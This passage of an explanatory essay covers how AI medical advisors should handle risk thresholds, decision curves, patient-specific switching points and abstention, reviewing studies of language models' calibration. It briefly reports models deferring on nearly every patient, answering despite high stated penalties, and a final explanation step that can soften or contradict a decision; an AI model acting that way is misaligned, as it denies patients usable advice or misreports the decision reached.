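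The reported probability of failure changed by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. Much of that was ordinary variation between runs of the same prompt, but for three of the four models the change was clearly larger than that variation. Mistral Medium 3.5 sometimes gave the threshold as its estimate. In one set of 80 cases, it did so 37 times when the prompt included the threshold and never when the prompt left it out.

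Kudum and colleagues then compared the models' own decisions under the 10-to-1 prompt with a program that applied the same costs to the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt. The figures are average losses for a pair of patches, one good and one bad:

| Model | Model decides, costs in the prompt | Code decides |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.55 | 1.13 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 2.48 | 1.01 |
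| GPT-5.5 | 3.74 | 1.08 |

Code did better with all four models, but it never beat rejecting every patch without looking at it, which would have cost 1.00. It accepted at most 2.25% of the patches. A medical advisor that behaved this way would send nearly everyone to the emergency department. Applying the costs correctly in code doesn't make a vague risk estimate precise enough to be useful at a demanding threshold.

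This evidence also comes from software engineering, from a sample in which exactly half the patches failed. The medical studies support the narrower point about probabilities. For the four diagnoses, repeated estimates from the same prompt typically differed by 9 to 11 points, while estimates made with the costs shown differed by 11 to 22 points.

#### What code can't fix

The formula needs calibrated probabilities, and most of the models in the triage reanalysis didn't provide them. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) shows how much poor calibration can raise costs in a system that either acts automatically or passes a case to a person for review. A wrong action cost as much as ten reviews. With a well-calibrated model, the formula's threshold gave an average cost of 0.248 per case, close to the 0.234 from a threshold fitted to past cases. With a badly calibrated model, it gave 0.99, nearly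 the cost of reviewing every case.

Fitting the cut-off to past cases can correct for this, as the triage researchers suggest, but it becomes unreliable at extreme ratios. At a ratio of 100, where a wrong action counts as much as 100 reviews, the fitted cut-off depended on a handful of errors. For one model it did worse on new cases than the formula, at 0.90 against the formula's 0.59. A hospital with a few hundred reviewed cases could reasonably fit a cut-off for a ratio of 5 or 10. For a ratio of 100, it would need many more cases or a better-calibrated model.

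Random variation in the estimates is a particular problem at low thresholds. If a chatbot puts the man's risk at 8% in one conversation and 3% in the next, code that applies a 5% threshold will give him opposite advice. Averaging several estimates helps. For a decision like a prostate biopsy, where validated prediction models exist, taking the probability from one of them and using the chatbot to discuss the decision is better.

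Code also handles only the decisions that its developer has listed. In an open conversation about several symptoms and treatments, stating the costs in the prompt may be the only practical option. In that case, the evidence favours using a capable model with reasoning on, asking it what to do rather than asking for a label such as "high risk", and keeping the cost ratios moderate. If safety depends on the exact threshold, the developer should narrow the task until code can apply that threshold.

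When a language model explains the decision in the last step, it can soften or contradict it. The program should therefore pass on the risk, the man's own answer and the result, so that the advisor can say, "You told me you would accept up to 19 unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer. At your risk it would take about 12, so a biopsy fits what you told me." If he replies that 19 now sounds too high, the program should ask for a new number and recalculate.

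## Should the advisor show how its advice depends on the threshold?

The man with an 8% risk may not want to tell the advisor how many unnecessary biopsies he would accept. The advisor can instead tell him where its advice changes and let him decide which side of that point he is on. Medical researchers use decision curves, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, to do something similar for groups of patients.

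### How to build and read a decision curve

Take the 1,000 people from the first section, 100 of whom have the disease. To draw a model's decision curve:

1. Choose a threshold, such as 5%.
2. Act on everyone whose estimated risk is at or above it, and count the true and false positives.
3. Calculate the net benefit, weighting each false positive by the odds at that same threshold.
4. Repeat this across the plausible range of thresholds and plot the results.
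5. Add a line for acting on everyone, and a line at zero for acting on no one.

With a cut-off of 5%, the model found 90 cases and raised 400 false alarms. Suppose that at 10% it finds 78 cases with 230 false alarms, and at 20% it finds 60 cases with 120 false alarms.

| Threshold | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of acting on everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.069 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 0.052 | 0 |
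| 20% | 0.030 | −0.125 |

At a threshold of 20%, each false alarm counts 0.25, so the model's net benefit is 0.060 − 0.120 × 0.25 = 0.030. Acting on everyone finds 100 cases and raises 900 false alarms at every threshold, but its net benefit falls as the threshold rises because each false alarm counts for more. It reaches zero at 10%, the share of people who have the disease.

At any threshold on the plot, the highest line is the best policy for people with that threshold. Here the model's line is highest at all three thresholds, but only if the software sets its cut-off to match each person's own threshold. If it acts at 20% for everybody, the net benefit for someone with a 5% threshold drops from 0.069 to 0.054, barely more than acting on everyone. If it acts at 5% for everybody, the net benefit for someone with a 20% threshold is −0.010, as in the first section.

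Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, rewrites the formula in a way that helps to explain a curve's height:

net benefit = share flagged × (share of flagged people who have the disease − t) / (1 − t)

At 20%, the model flags 18% of people and a third of them have the disease, so the net benefit is again 0.030. A low net benefit can therefore mean that the model flags few people, or that the share of flagged people who have the disease is barely above the threshold. Hoessly suggests plotting this share next to the decision curve, because decision curves often shrink towards zero at high thresholds and become hard to compare.

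### What a hospital can learn from the curve

If everyone at a hospital agrees on a threshold, the hospital needs only one point on the curve. Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, point out that the full curve is most useful when people disagree. If one model has the highest line across the whole plausible range, the hospital can buy it without agreeing on a threshold, but if two models' lines cross inside the range, the choice depends on the threshold.

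The curve can also settle cases where the usual measures conflict. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models that predict the result of a prostate biopsy. The Sunnybrook model ranked patients better than the PCPT model, with an AUC of 0.67 against 0.61, but it was somewhat miscalibrated. A hospital can't tell from those two facts which model would do more good, but net benefit reflects both ranking and calibration.

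Where doctors currently act on everyone, a model's benefit is easier to understand as the number of procedures avoided. At a threshold of 10%, nine false alarms are as bad as one missed case, so the model's lead of 0.052 is worth as much as avoiding 47 unnecessary biopsies per 100 people without missing a cancer. The hospital can then ask whether that is worth the effort of collecting the model's inputs. Vickers and colleagues note that a small lead wouldn't justify a model that needs a risky invasive test.

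Before trusting the plot, a buyer should check that the researchers named the decision, fixed a reasonable range of thresholds in advance, and corrected for overfitting, which makes a model look better on the data used to build it than on new data. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) recommends all three. It also warns against claiming success over a "wide range" of thresholds when the model does worse than biopsying everyone at thresholds of about 10%, where most real decisions would fall.

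The hospital's patients must also resemble the ones in the study. Kerr and colleagues give an example in which the same test result means a 1.6% risk of disease where 1% of the population has it, and a 15.5% risk where 10% do. Acting on everyone is hard to improve on when the disease is common, but it is a poor policy at all but the lowest thresholds when the disease is rare.

### Why the curve can't choose the threshold

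Kerr and colleagues explain why it is a mistake to choose the threshold at the curve's highest point. Anyone can draw the curve from patients' estimated risks and outcomes alone, and those data don't measure how bad a biopsy or a missed cancer is. The weight on false alarms also changes along the axis, so the 0.069 at 5% and the 0.030 at 20% are results for people with different values and can't show that 5% is the better threshold. Apart from statistical noise, a well-calibrated model's curve never rises as the threshold increases, so picking the peak would usually mean acting on everybody.

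Mali, Salahuddin and colleagues (2026) make this mistake in *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT*, with a model that looks for bowel cancer that has spread to the liver. They report that net benefit is highest at a threshold of about 50%, and infer that the model offers the greatest clinical advantage there. But in their own data, net benefit is higher at low thresholds. Of 930 test patients, 410 had metastases. At a cut-off of about 44%, the model found 338 of them and raised 91 false alarms, for a net benefit of 0.29. At a threshold of 5%, acting on all 930 patients would give a net benefit of 0.41, and the model's curve overlaps the line for acting on everyone at low thresholds.

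Mali and colleagues may have been looking at the widest gap between the model and the two default policies, which Kerr and colleagues describe as a separate misconception. For a well-calibrated model, the lead over the better default is always largest where the threshold equals the prevalence:

- Below the prevalence, acting on everyone is the better default, and the model's lead over it grows as the threshold rises.
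- Above the prevalence, acting on no one is the better default, and the model's lead shrinks.

In the table above, the lead is 0.016 at a threshold of 5%, 0.052 at 10% and 0.030 at 20%, so it is widest at the prevalence, 10%. Choosing the threshold with the widest lead therefore gives the same result as Youden's index, and that threshold depends on how common the disease is, not on how bad the errors are. In the liver study, the prevalence was 44% partly because the test set included 197 patients from another collection who all had metastases. Without them, it would have been 29%.

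Below a threshold of about 30%, the model in that study had no advantage over acting on everyone. It therefore doesn't help a patient who thinks a missed metastasis is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

*Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* similarly reports a maximum net benefit at thresholds between 25% and 30%, in a study where 33.8% of the patients had sepsis. It warns that its "optimized" thresholds won't transfer to emergency departments, where 5% to 15% of patients have sepsis. But even a study with the same prevalence as those departments couldn't find the best threshold by looking for the maximum net benefit.

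Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, avoid picking a peak on the curve by deciding in advance to focus on thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending a breast cell sample for further review. However, they treat the curve's threshold as separate from their software's cut-off, which they set with Youden's index at a median of 50%. The curve's value at 10% applies only if the software's cut-off is also 10%. In their data, a lower cut-off found 6 more cancers and raised 45 more false alarms, or 7.5 per extra cancer, so it would suit anyone with a threshold below about 12%.

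### Why the curve can't advise one patient

A decision curve shows what happens when a hospital applies a policy to many people. The man with an 8% risk only needs to know whether his threshold is above or below 8%. The model's net benefit of 0.069 for people like the father doesn't help him decide which. Vickers and colleagues describe decision curves as a research tool and advise against using them directly in the clinic.

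He might still use the curve to check whether the model is any good for people with his threshold. Even this can mislead, because a point on the curve comes from everyone in the study, including people with quite different thresholds. Kerr and colleagues give an example with two models and two groups of patients:

| | Group with a 40% threshold | Group with a 60% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Model I | 0.202 | 0.140 |
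| Model II, read from the curve for everyone | 0.196 | 0.134 |
| Model II, calculated within the group | 0.143 | 0.191 |

Model II is much better for the group with a 60% threshold, because its risk estimates are distributed differently in the two groups. The overall curves wrongly suggest that Model I is slightly better for both groups. If older men tend to have both higher thresholds and higher risks, a hospital should draw a separate curve for them.

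### Miscalibrated estimates

If a model is miscalibrated, its decision curve correctly shows what happens when people take the model's estimates at face value. Kerr and colleagues imagine a model that doubles everyone's risk. A doctor who relied on it and used a 6% threshold would treat people whose estimated risk is between 6% and 12%, although their real risk is between 3% and 6%.

Hoessly explains that overestimating risk adds low-risk people to the treated group, which can make the model worse than treating no one, especially at high thresholds. Underestimating risk leaves high-risk people untreated, which can make the model worse than treating everyone, especially at low thresholds.

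Part of this loss is easy to recover. Suppose the model in the 1,000-person example halves every risk, so that a stated 10% is really 20%. Someone with a 10% threshold then gets the results of a 20% cut-off, which are 60 cases found and 120 false alarms. The net benefit is 0.047 instead of 0.052, a loss equivalent to finding about 6 fewer cases per 1,000 people. Millard and colleagues propose adding a second line to the plot to show the best net benefit any cut-off could achieve at each threshold. If that line is well above the model's own curve, the hospital should recalibrate the model before looking for a better one.

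### Several actions and several thresholds

One risk estimate can inform several decisions. A doctor might use a cardiovascular risk score to decide on both statins and a lifestyle programme, each with its own threshold. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues explain that the two net benefits shouldn't simply be added, because one counts people correctly given statins and the other counts people correctly given the programme. If the programme prevents half as many heart attacks and strokes as statins do, its net benefit should count half as much. Adding the weighted net benefits also assumes that neither treatment changes the other's benefit. A general chatbot would need a curve for each action it can recommend and an estimate of how much each matters.

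Combining people with different thresholds raises a similar problem. An alternative to decision curves here is cost curves, which plot expected loss, so lower is better. Millard and colleagues compare decision curves with one kind of cost curve, the Brier curve, and prove that at any single threshold the same model is better on both. The overall rankings can still differ, because decision curves give every true positive the same value, while Brier curves use the same sum of the two costs for every person.

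Suppose model A's net benefit is 0.010 higher than model B's at a threshold of 5%, and 0.011 lower at 20%. If half the patients have a threshold of 5% and half have 20%, model B has the higher average net benefit. Rescaling the costs to sum to 1 multiplies each difference by 1 − t, where t is the threshold. The differences become 0.0095 in favour of model A and 0.0088 in favour of model B, so model A now has the higher average.

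Flores and colleagues think net benefit is ill-suited to averaging and prefer to average loss over a plausible range. Millard and colleagues reply that the Brier curve's assumption often fails too, for example when one treatment is both more effective and more expensive than another. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues add that some decisions matter far more than others. A diagnosis might make little difference to one group with a threshold of 10% and be a matter of life or death for another with a threshold of 11%, so giving both equal weight in an average would be meaningless. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* nevertheless adds up net benefit over a range of thresholds to evaluate screening for opioid misuse. The validity of that score depends on the assumption that every case found is equally valuable at every threshold.

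The dispute matters to a developer who has to choose one model for everybody, but it doesn't affect what the advisor should tell the man about his biopsy, because he has only one threshold.

### Can people understand these displays?

Even specialists struggle with decision curves. Vickers and colleagues mention a respected epidemiologist who had found at most a couple of people able to explain them, and speakers who showed a decision curve and admitted they didn't understand it. These anecdotes don't show how many doctors or patients can read a curve correctly. But if researchers misread curves in their own papers, an advisor shouldn't expect a worried patient to do better. Vickers and colleagues suggest labelling the vertical axis "benefit" and the horizontal axis "preference", with "I'm worried about disease" at one end and "I'm worried about biopsy" at the other.

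Counts of people are a more promising format, because a patient can follow them without knowing what net benefit is. Kerr and colleagues' software can plot how many of 1,000 people a model would flag at each threshold, and how many of those would have the disease. In their simulated data, about 746 of 1,000 men would go for a biopsy at a 20% threshold, and about 328 of them have cancer.

Risk communication researchers call counts like these natural frequencies. An icon array presents them as a picture. For the man's decision, the advisor could show 100 small figures, with the 8 men who have cancer in one colour and the 92 who would have the biopsy unnecessarily in another. In the Cochrane review described in the section on asking, decision aids, which often use such numbers and pictures, greatly improved people's understanding of risk. This gives the format some indirect support, though the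 review can't show how much of the improvement came from it.

### Telling one person where the advice changes

The advisor can work out the point at which its advice changes, here called the switching point, from the risk alone. A person who would accept R unnecessary biopsies per cancer found has a threshold of 1/(1 + R). The advice changes when that threshold equals the person's risk, p:

p = 1 / (1 + R)

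R = (1 − p) / p

For the man with an 8% risk, R is 0.92/0.08 = 11.5. The advisor can round this and say, "If you would accept about 12 or more unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer, it makes sense to have the biopsy. Otherwise, it makes sense to wait." The father, who would accept 19, then knows that he should have it, and the man who would accept only 4 knows that he should wait, without either telling the advisor how many they would accept.

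The advisor should make clear whether it is counting all biopsies or only unnecessary ones. Vickers and colleagues describe a doctor who wouldn't do "more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer". That total includes the biopsy that finds the cancer, so 9 are unnecessary. The difference hardly matters at a risk of 8%, but at 40% it takes 2.5 biopsies in total to find one cancer, and only 1.5 of them are unnecessary.

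The switching point is also no more precise than the risk estimate. If the man's risk could reasonably be anywhere from 6% to 10%, the switching point ranges from about 16 down to 9. The advisor should then say "somewhere around 10 to 15" and treat a man who would accept 12 as undecided.

For preventive treatment, the switching point is the number of people who must take the drug to prevent one event. For a statin that cuts a 7% risk by 40%, that is about 36, so the advisor could say, "The statin makes sense if you think a 1 in 36 chance of avoiding a heart attack or stroke is worth taking a tablet every day for ten years." It should also mention the side effects.

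Conditional advice has some practical advantages over asking for a ratio. It works in a printed letter or a laboratory report, where the reader cannot reply. A couple can discuss it at home, and a doctor can check it with one division. It also shows how close the decision is, which a plain "wait" does not.

### Objections to conditional advice

The most obvious objection is that the advisor leaves the hardest judgment to the patient. A man who has never thought about biopsies may not know whether 12 unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found is a lot. The advisor can make this easier by giving the counts, 8 cancers and 92 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men, before the ratio. It should also explain what a biopsy involves and what waiting would mean, such as regular checks and perhaps a biopsy later.

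If patients would still rather be told what to do, the advisor can recommend an option based on its declared default and state the ratio it used.

The objection is much stronger when the person is frightened or in danger. As with asking, the advisor should then make a firm recommendation instead. The recommendation can still include a condition, such as "Go to the emergency department if your glucose is above this level", because a person in a crisis can check a glucose reading much more easily than they can work out their own values.

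The range the advisor shows can also steer people. If it says most men would accept between 4 and 19 unnecessary biopsies, 12 looks moderate. If it shows a scale from 10 to 100, a man who would have said 15 may feel that he isn't taking cancer seriously. Researchers face the same problem when they choose the range of thresholds to plot on a decision curve. Vickers and colleagues end theirs at 20% because they consider it unreasonable to demand a higher risk before a prostate biopsy, and a patient who sees only that plot might assume nobody disagrees.

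Giving the switching point without a range removes some of this influence, but not all of it. The number itself may pull people's answers towards 12, and their answers also depend on whether the advisor mentions the 8 cancers or the 92 unnecessary biopsies first. A developer can test for this order effect by randomly varying the order and checking whether people's choices change. For a serious decision, the advisor could ask for the person's own number before revealing the switching point.

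### Showing the switching point only when people would disagree

Like a question about values, the switching point matters only when the risk is inside the disputed range. If thresholds for a prostate biopsy again run from 5% to 20%, that range is 4 to 19 unnecessary biopsies per cancer found:

| Risk | Switching point | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | Wait |
| 8% | 11.5 | Depends on the man |
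| 15% | 5.7 | Depends on the man |
| 30% | 2.3 | Have the biopsy |

If the 1,000 people in the earlier example faced this decision, 510 would have a risk below 5% and 180 would have a risk of 20% or more. Those 690 would get a plain recommendation, and only the remaining 310 would get conditional advice. This greatly reduces the burden without giving worse advice to anyone whose threshold is inside the range.

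People with unusual values lose out when the advisor gives only a recommendation. A man with a 2% risk who would accept 60 unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found should have a biopsy by his own standards, but the advisor tells him to wait. The advisor can deal with this by adding a short note that most readers can ignore: "At your risk, doctors would do about 49 unnecessary biopsies for each cancer they found, which is more than most men would accept. If you feel differently, tell me."

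Under this approach, the range determines who gets a choice. If the developer sets the lower end at 10%, the advisor will tell the man with an 8% risk to wait, and the father will never learn that his values favored a biopsy. The developer should therefore base the range on studies of patients as well as the opinions of clinicians, publish it, and make it wider when the evidence is thin. A switching point takes only a minute to read, and without it someone may miss a biopsy they would have wanted. For the same reason, the advisor should show the switching point when the uncertainty around a risk estimate crosses the edge of the range.

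## When should the advisor abstain?

The advisor can abstain from advising the man with an 8% risk. That could mean reporting the 8% without a recommendation, passing his case to a clinician, or refusing to discuss it.

The right choice depends on what the advisor is unsure about. If it doubts the facts, because a test result is missing or the estimate is unreliable, a urologist can help by examining the patient or ordering another test. The advisor may instead trust the 8% estimate but not know how the patient weighs a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy, which a urologist wouldn't know without asking either. If that is the only doubt, the patient needs the estimate and some time to think. Refusing to answer helps in neither case, because the patient loses the estimate along with the advice.

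### When abstaining costs less than advising

In 1970 C. K. Chow showed that a classifier should answer only if its probability of being right is high enough, given the cost of declining. Medical advice needs a slightly more general rule, because the two kinds of error have different costs.

Let D be the cost of abstaining, with p, M and F as before.

- Waiting costs p × M on average, so abstaining is better than waiting if p > D/M.
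- Acting costs (1 − p) × F on average, so abstaining is better than acting if p < 1 − D/F.

The advisor should therefore abstain when

D/M < p < 1 − D/F

Suppose a miss costs 10, an unnecessary biopsy costs 1 and abstaining costs 0.5. The advisor should then abstain between 5% and 50%. At a risk of 8%, waiting costs 0.80, a biopsy costs 0.92 and abstaining costs 0.50. The range shrinks quickly as abstaining gets more expensive:

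| Cost of abstaining | Abstain when the risk is |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% to 90% |
| 0.25 | 2.5% to 75% |
| 0.5 | 5% to 50% |
| 0.8 | 8% to 20% |
| More than 0.91 | Never |

The range disappears when D reaches M × F/(M + F), which is 10/11, or about 0.91. Both ends are then at 9.1%, the ordinary threshold for a cost ratio of 10.

A developer who lets the advisor abstain still has to decide how bad each kind of error is, and also how bad it is to abstain. An advisor that abstains when a patient's risk is between 5% and 50% behaves as if a miss were 10 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and abstaining were half as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

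### What the patient does next

D is a single number in the formula, but in practice it depends on what happens after the advisor abstains. If a clinician takes over, it includes the appointment, the delay and the clinician's own mistakes. Suppose the appointment costs 0.2, and the clinician misses 10% of cancers and orders a biopsy for 10% of healthy men. Then

D = 0.2 + 0.1 × p × 10 + 0.1 × (1 − p) × 1 = 0.3 + 0.9p

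and the advisor should pass on cases between about 3% and 37%. This is Pauker and Kassirer's scheme from the first section, with a clinician in place of the test.

A handover is useful only if the clinician can learn something new or judge better than the advisor. For example, the blood marker splits 100 men at 8% risk into 80 at 1% and 20 at 36%. Without the marker, the best advice at a cost ratio of 10 is to wait, at an average cost equivalent to 0.80 unnecessary biopsies per man. With it, the 80 wait and the 20 have a biopsy, and the average cost falls to 0.21. Sending a man for the marker is worthwhile if the burden on him is less than about 0.6 of an unnecessary biopsy. If the urologist has only the same 8% estimate to go on, the referral only adds delay.

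Some patients also never reach the clinician. A person who gets no recommendation will usually carry on as before, so abstaining often has the same effect as telling them to wait. At a risk of 20%, with the original costs, waiting costs 2.0, acting 0.8 and a successful handover 0.5. If patients who don't follow up simply wait, abstaining beats acting only if more than 80% of patients see the clinician.

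### Systems that hand cases to clinicians

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023) introduced CoDoC, a system that learns to decide for each scan whether to accept a diagnostic model's opinion or use the normal clinical process. In British breast screening, that process is two readers, with arbitration when they disagree. CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than that process at the same false-negative rate, so it was better at any cost ratio. It can beat both the model and the clinicians because they make different mistakes. However, Google DeepMind (2023), which developed CoDoC with Google Research, describes the settings as hypothetical, and the mammograms came from a de-identified dataset rather than from women awaiting results.

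The first reader also matters. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared four ways of looking for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a life-threatening lung condition, on chest X-rays:

| Who reads the X-ray | Accuracy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| AI first, physician if the AI is unsure | 86.9% (83.5–90.3%) |
| AI alone | 84.7% (80.6–88.7%) |
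| Physician first, AI if the physician is unsure | 82.4% (78.1–86.2%) |
| Physician alone | 80.8% (76.7–85.0%) |

When the AI went first, it could decide up to 79% of cases by itself. Because the AI was more accurate than the physicians, this probably explains much of the AI-first arrangement's lead over the physician-first one. However, the intervals overlap, and accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm equally, although a missed case is probably worse when the condition is this dangerous.

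An advisor may do well to hand over a case even when it is fairly confident, if a human expert is better at that kind of case. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better than the model at diagnosing cirrhosis but worse at diagnosing early scarring of the liver. A system that used both reduced the need for radiologists to assess scans by 74% to 92%.

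A better method can also perform as well with fewer handovers. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, trained a system to use the uncertainty of its own diagnosis in deciding when to defer. For fluid around the lungs, it handed over 36% of patients, against 69% for a version without that information. Both had an F1 score of 0.96, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged patients who have the disease. The score therefore also builds in a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms, and nobody chose that trade-off for these patients.

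Stored scans can't show what happens to someone who waits for a clinician, which may be the largest part of D. The Swedish mammography trial involved real patients, but at least one radiologist read every scan, so it doesn't show what happens when software decides the easy cases alone.

### Confidence targets

A general chatbot has no trained handover system, but a developer can tell it when to abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a confidence target in the prompt. The prompt might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.

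To see where the 75% comes from, let c be the chance that the answer is right and L the penalty for a wrong one. Answering earns c − (1 − c) × L on average, which is above zero when

c > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 3, that is 75%. (The paper itself printed a penalty of 2 for this target, as *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* points out, which would make the right target 67%.)

A single target works for trivia, where one wrong answer is as bad as another, but a medical prompt needs a separate target for each answer. In the biopsy example, a missed cancer costs 10, an unnecessary biopsy costs 1 and passing the man on costs 0.5. The advisor should therefore be 95% sure that he is healthy before telling him to wait, but only 50% sure that he has cancer before recommending a biopsy. Suppose another man's risk is 20%. An advisor with a single target of 75% would tell him to wait, because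 it is 80% sure that he is healthy. The expected cost of waiting is 2.0, compared with 0.5 for passing him on.

### Do language models abstain when mistakes cost more?

Even with a single target, models abstain too little. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The prompts stated targets of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. All four models abstained more as the target rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 each would have scored higher by never answering.

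*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found that models hardly abstained more often when the penalty for a wrong answer rose. It tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, on school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. Penalties ranged from 0.1 to 100. At 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models still answered almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, only 26% of GPT-5-mini's decisions about whether to answer were right given its own stated confidence. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference.

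The paper concludes that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't act on it. This is only partly convincing for the hardest test, where the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from 47 to 85 percentage points. When the researchers themselves applied the formula to the models' stated confidence, every model's score improved. GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale where always abstaining scores 0. But all ten scores stayed negative, because a correct rule can't make up for confidence that is far too high.

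These models erred towards answering, but models can also defer too often. They deferred on nearly every patient for some of the four diagnoses in the section on stated costs.

### Where models set their own limit

Confidence does influence abstention, at least on simpler questions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this in four phases:

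1. The models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the options, and calibrated it on other questions.
2. The models saw the same questions with an extra option to abstain.
3. The researchers altered the internal activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B, to make it more or less confident.
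4. They told the models to abstain below a stated confidence, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

The second phase gives each model's default limit, the confidence at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain. The formula for c converts this limit into an implied penalty.

| Model | Default limit | Implied penalty for a wrong answer | Questions it declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 3.3 | 57% |
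| DeepSeek | 74% | 2.8 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39% | 0.6 | 27% |

So default limits for abstaining vary between models, as default thresholds for triage do. These limits also depend on the prompt, which urged the models to be "safe" rather than "sorry" and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

When GPT-4o could abstain, 69% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 64% when it had to answer every question. But its correct answers fell from 64% of all questions to 30%, while its wrong answers fell from 36% to 13%. Abstaining is an improvement only if a wrong answer does at least 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. A developer who reports accuracy only on answered questions hides the drop in correct answers.

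The third phase showed that confidence was a cause of abstention and not just associated with it. Gemma declined 7% of questions when the researchers raised its confidence as far as they could, and 67% when they lowered it as far.

In the fourth phase, all the models abstained more as the stated limit rose, but most gave the wrong weight to their own confidence. If a model follows the instruction exactly, one extra point of confidence offsets one extra point on the stated limit. An extra point of confidence offset only 0.66 points for Gemma, which underweighted its confidence, and 1.80 points for GPT-4o, which overweighted it. DeepSeek was close to correct at 1.05. GPT-4o and Gemma were also too cautious when fairly sure. At 80% confidence, they should have been undecided between answering and abstaining only when the stated limit was 80%, but GPT-4o was already undecided at a limit of 46%,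 and Gemma at about 54%.

### The wording can matter more than the limit

Gemma's results in the fourth phase came from a reworded prompt. With the original wording, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated limit reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a limit of 100%.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* separated the effect of the prompt's wording from the effect of the number in it. Its main tests gave short factual questions to 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated a confidence target, and in some conditions it also told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain".

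- Adding that line at a target of 75% raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%.
- With the line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed the rate by −0.8 percentage points.
- Without the line, the same increase in the target lowered the rate by 5.5 points.

One model made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of questions, such as abstaining at a low target and answering at a higher one. The models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy can't fully explain this, because the small models barely responded to the target even when the prompt stated the probability that their answer was right. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond in that test, but when they had to judge their own answers, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rate by only about 3 percentage points.

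Different prompts probably explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Kumaran and colleagues told the models to estimate their confidence and compare it with a stated threshold, and offered abstention as a numbered option. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, the models had to work out the threshold from a penalty. Model size may matter too, since the four frontier models responded to higher targets. None of these tests involved patients. The tests are good evidence that a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is weighing the stakes, but weak evidence about how often a current medical chatbot would abstain.

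### Applying the limits in code

Separate software can apply the two ends of the abstention range, just as it can apply a single threshold. This guarantees that the advisor never becomes more willing to answer as mistakes become more serious. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, software compared a recalibrated estimate of the probability that each answer was right with the target. It let through 46% of answers at a target of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%.

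The recalibration has to be fitted to the kind of questions the advisor will answer, though. When the researcher fitted it to one set of trivia questions and used it on a set with more obscure subjects, the software let through 29% of answers at a target of 75% and scored worse than never answering. Similarly, limits that a hospital calibrates on adults in the emergency department may not work for children or for messages sent from home.

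A simple way to detect doubts about the facts is to ask the model twice. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer a question twice, judge whether the answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. With a stated penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.17. A medical advisor could do the same with its risk estimates, and pass the case on if one estimate falls below the threshold and the other above it. The check can't catch a mistake the model makes both times.

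### When only the values are in doubt

The case for withholding a recommendation is strongest when the risk estimate is good, the decision can wait and reasonable people would make different choices. All three are true of the man with an 8% risk. He can take a week to think, and the advisor has no better claim than he does to decide how bad a biopsy is. Giving him the 8% estimate without a recommendation leaves that judgment to him and keeps no information from him.

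Giving only the risk is rarely the best way to abstain, however. He can decide much better if the advisor also gives him the switching point from the previous section. The risk alone is more suitable when the reader is a clinician who is about to discuss the options with the patient anyway, such as a urologist receiving a laboratory report.

Reporting only the risk still favours waiting, because a biopsy happens only if someone books it. An advisor that tells a patient his risk is 8% should make both options equally easy by also explaining how to arrange a biopsy and when to repeat the blood test if he decides against one.

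### When delay is dangerous

Referring someone to a clinician in an emergency is still a recommendation, because the advisor has to say how soon to go. When ChatGPT Health missed emergencies, following its advice would still have brought every patient to a clinician within 48 hours, but perhaps too late. An unsure advisor should therefore refer the person to a service that can assess them now, such as an emergency department or a staffed telephone line, and explain why: "I can't tell from here whether this is serious, and it could get worse quickly."

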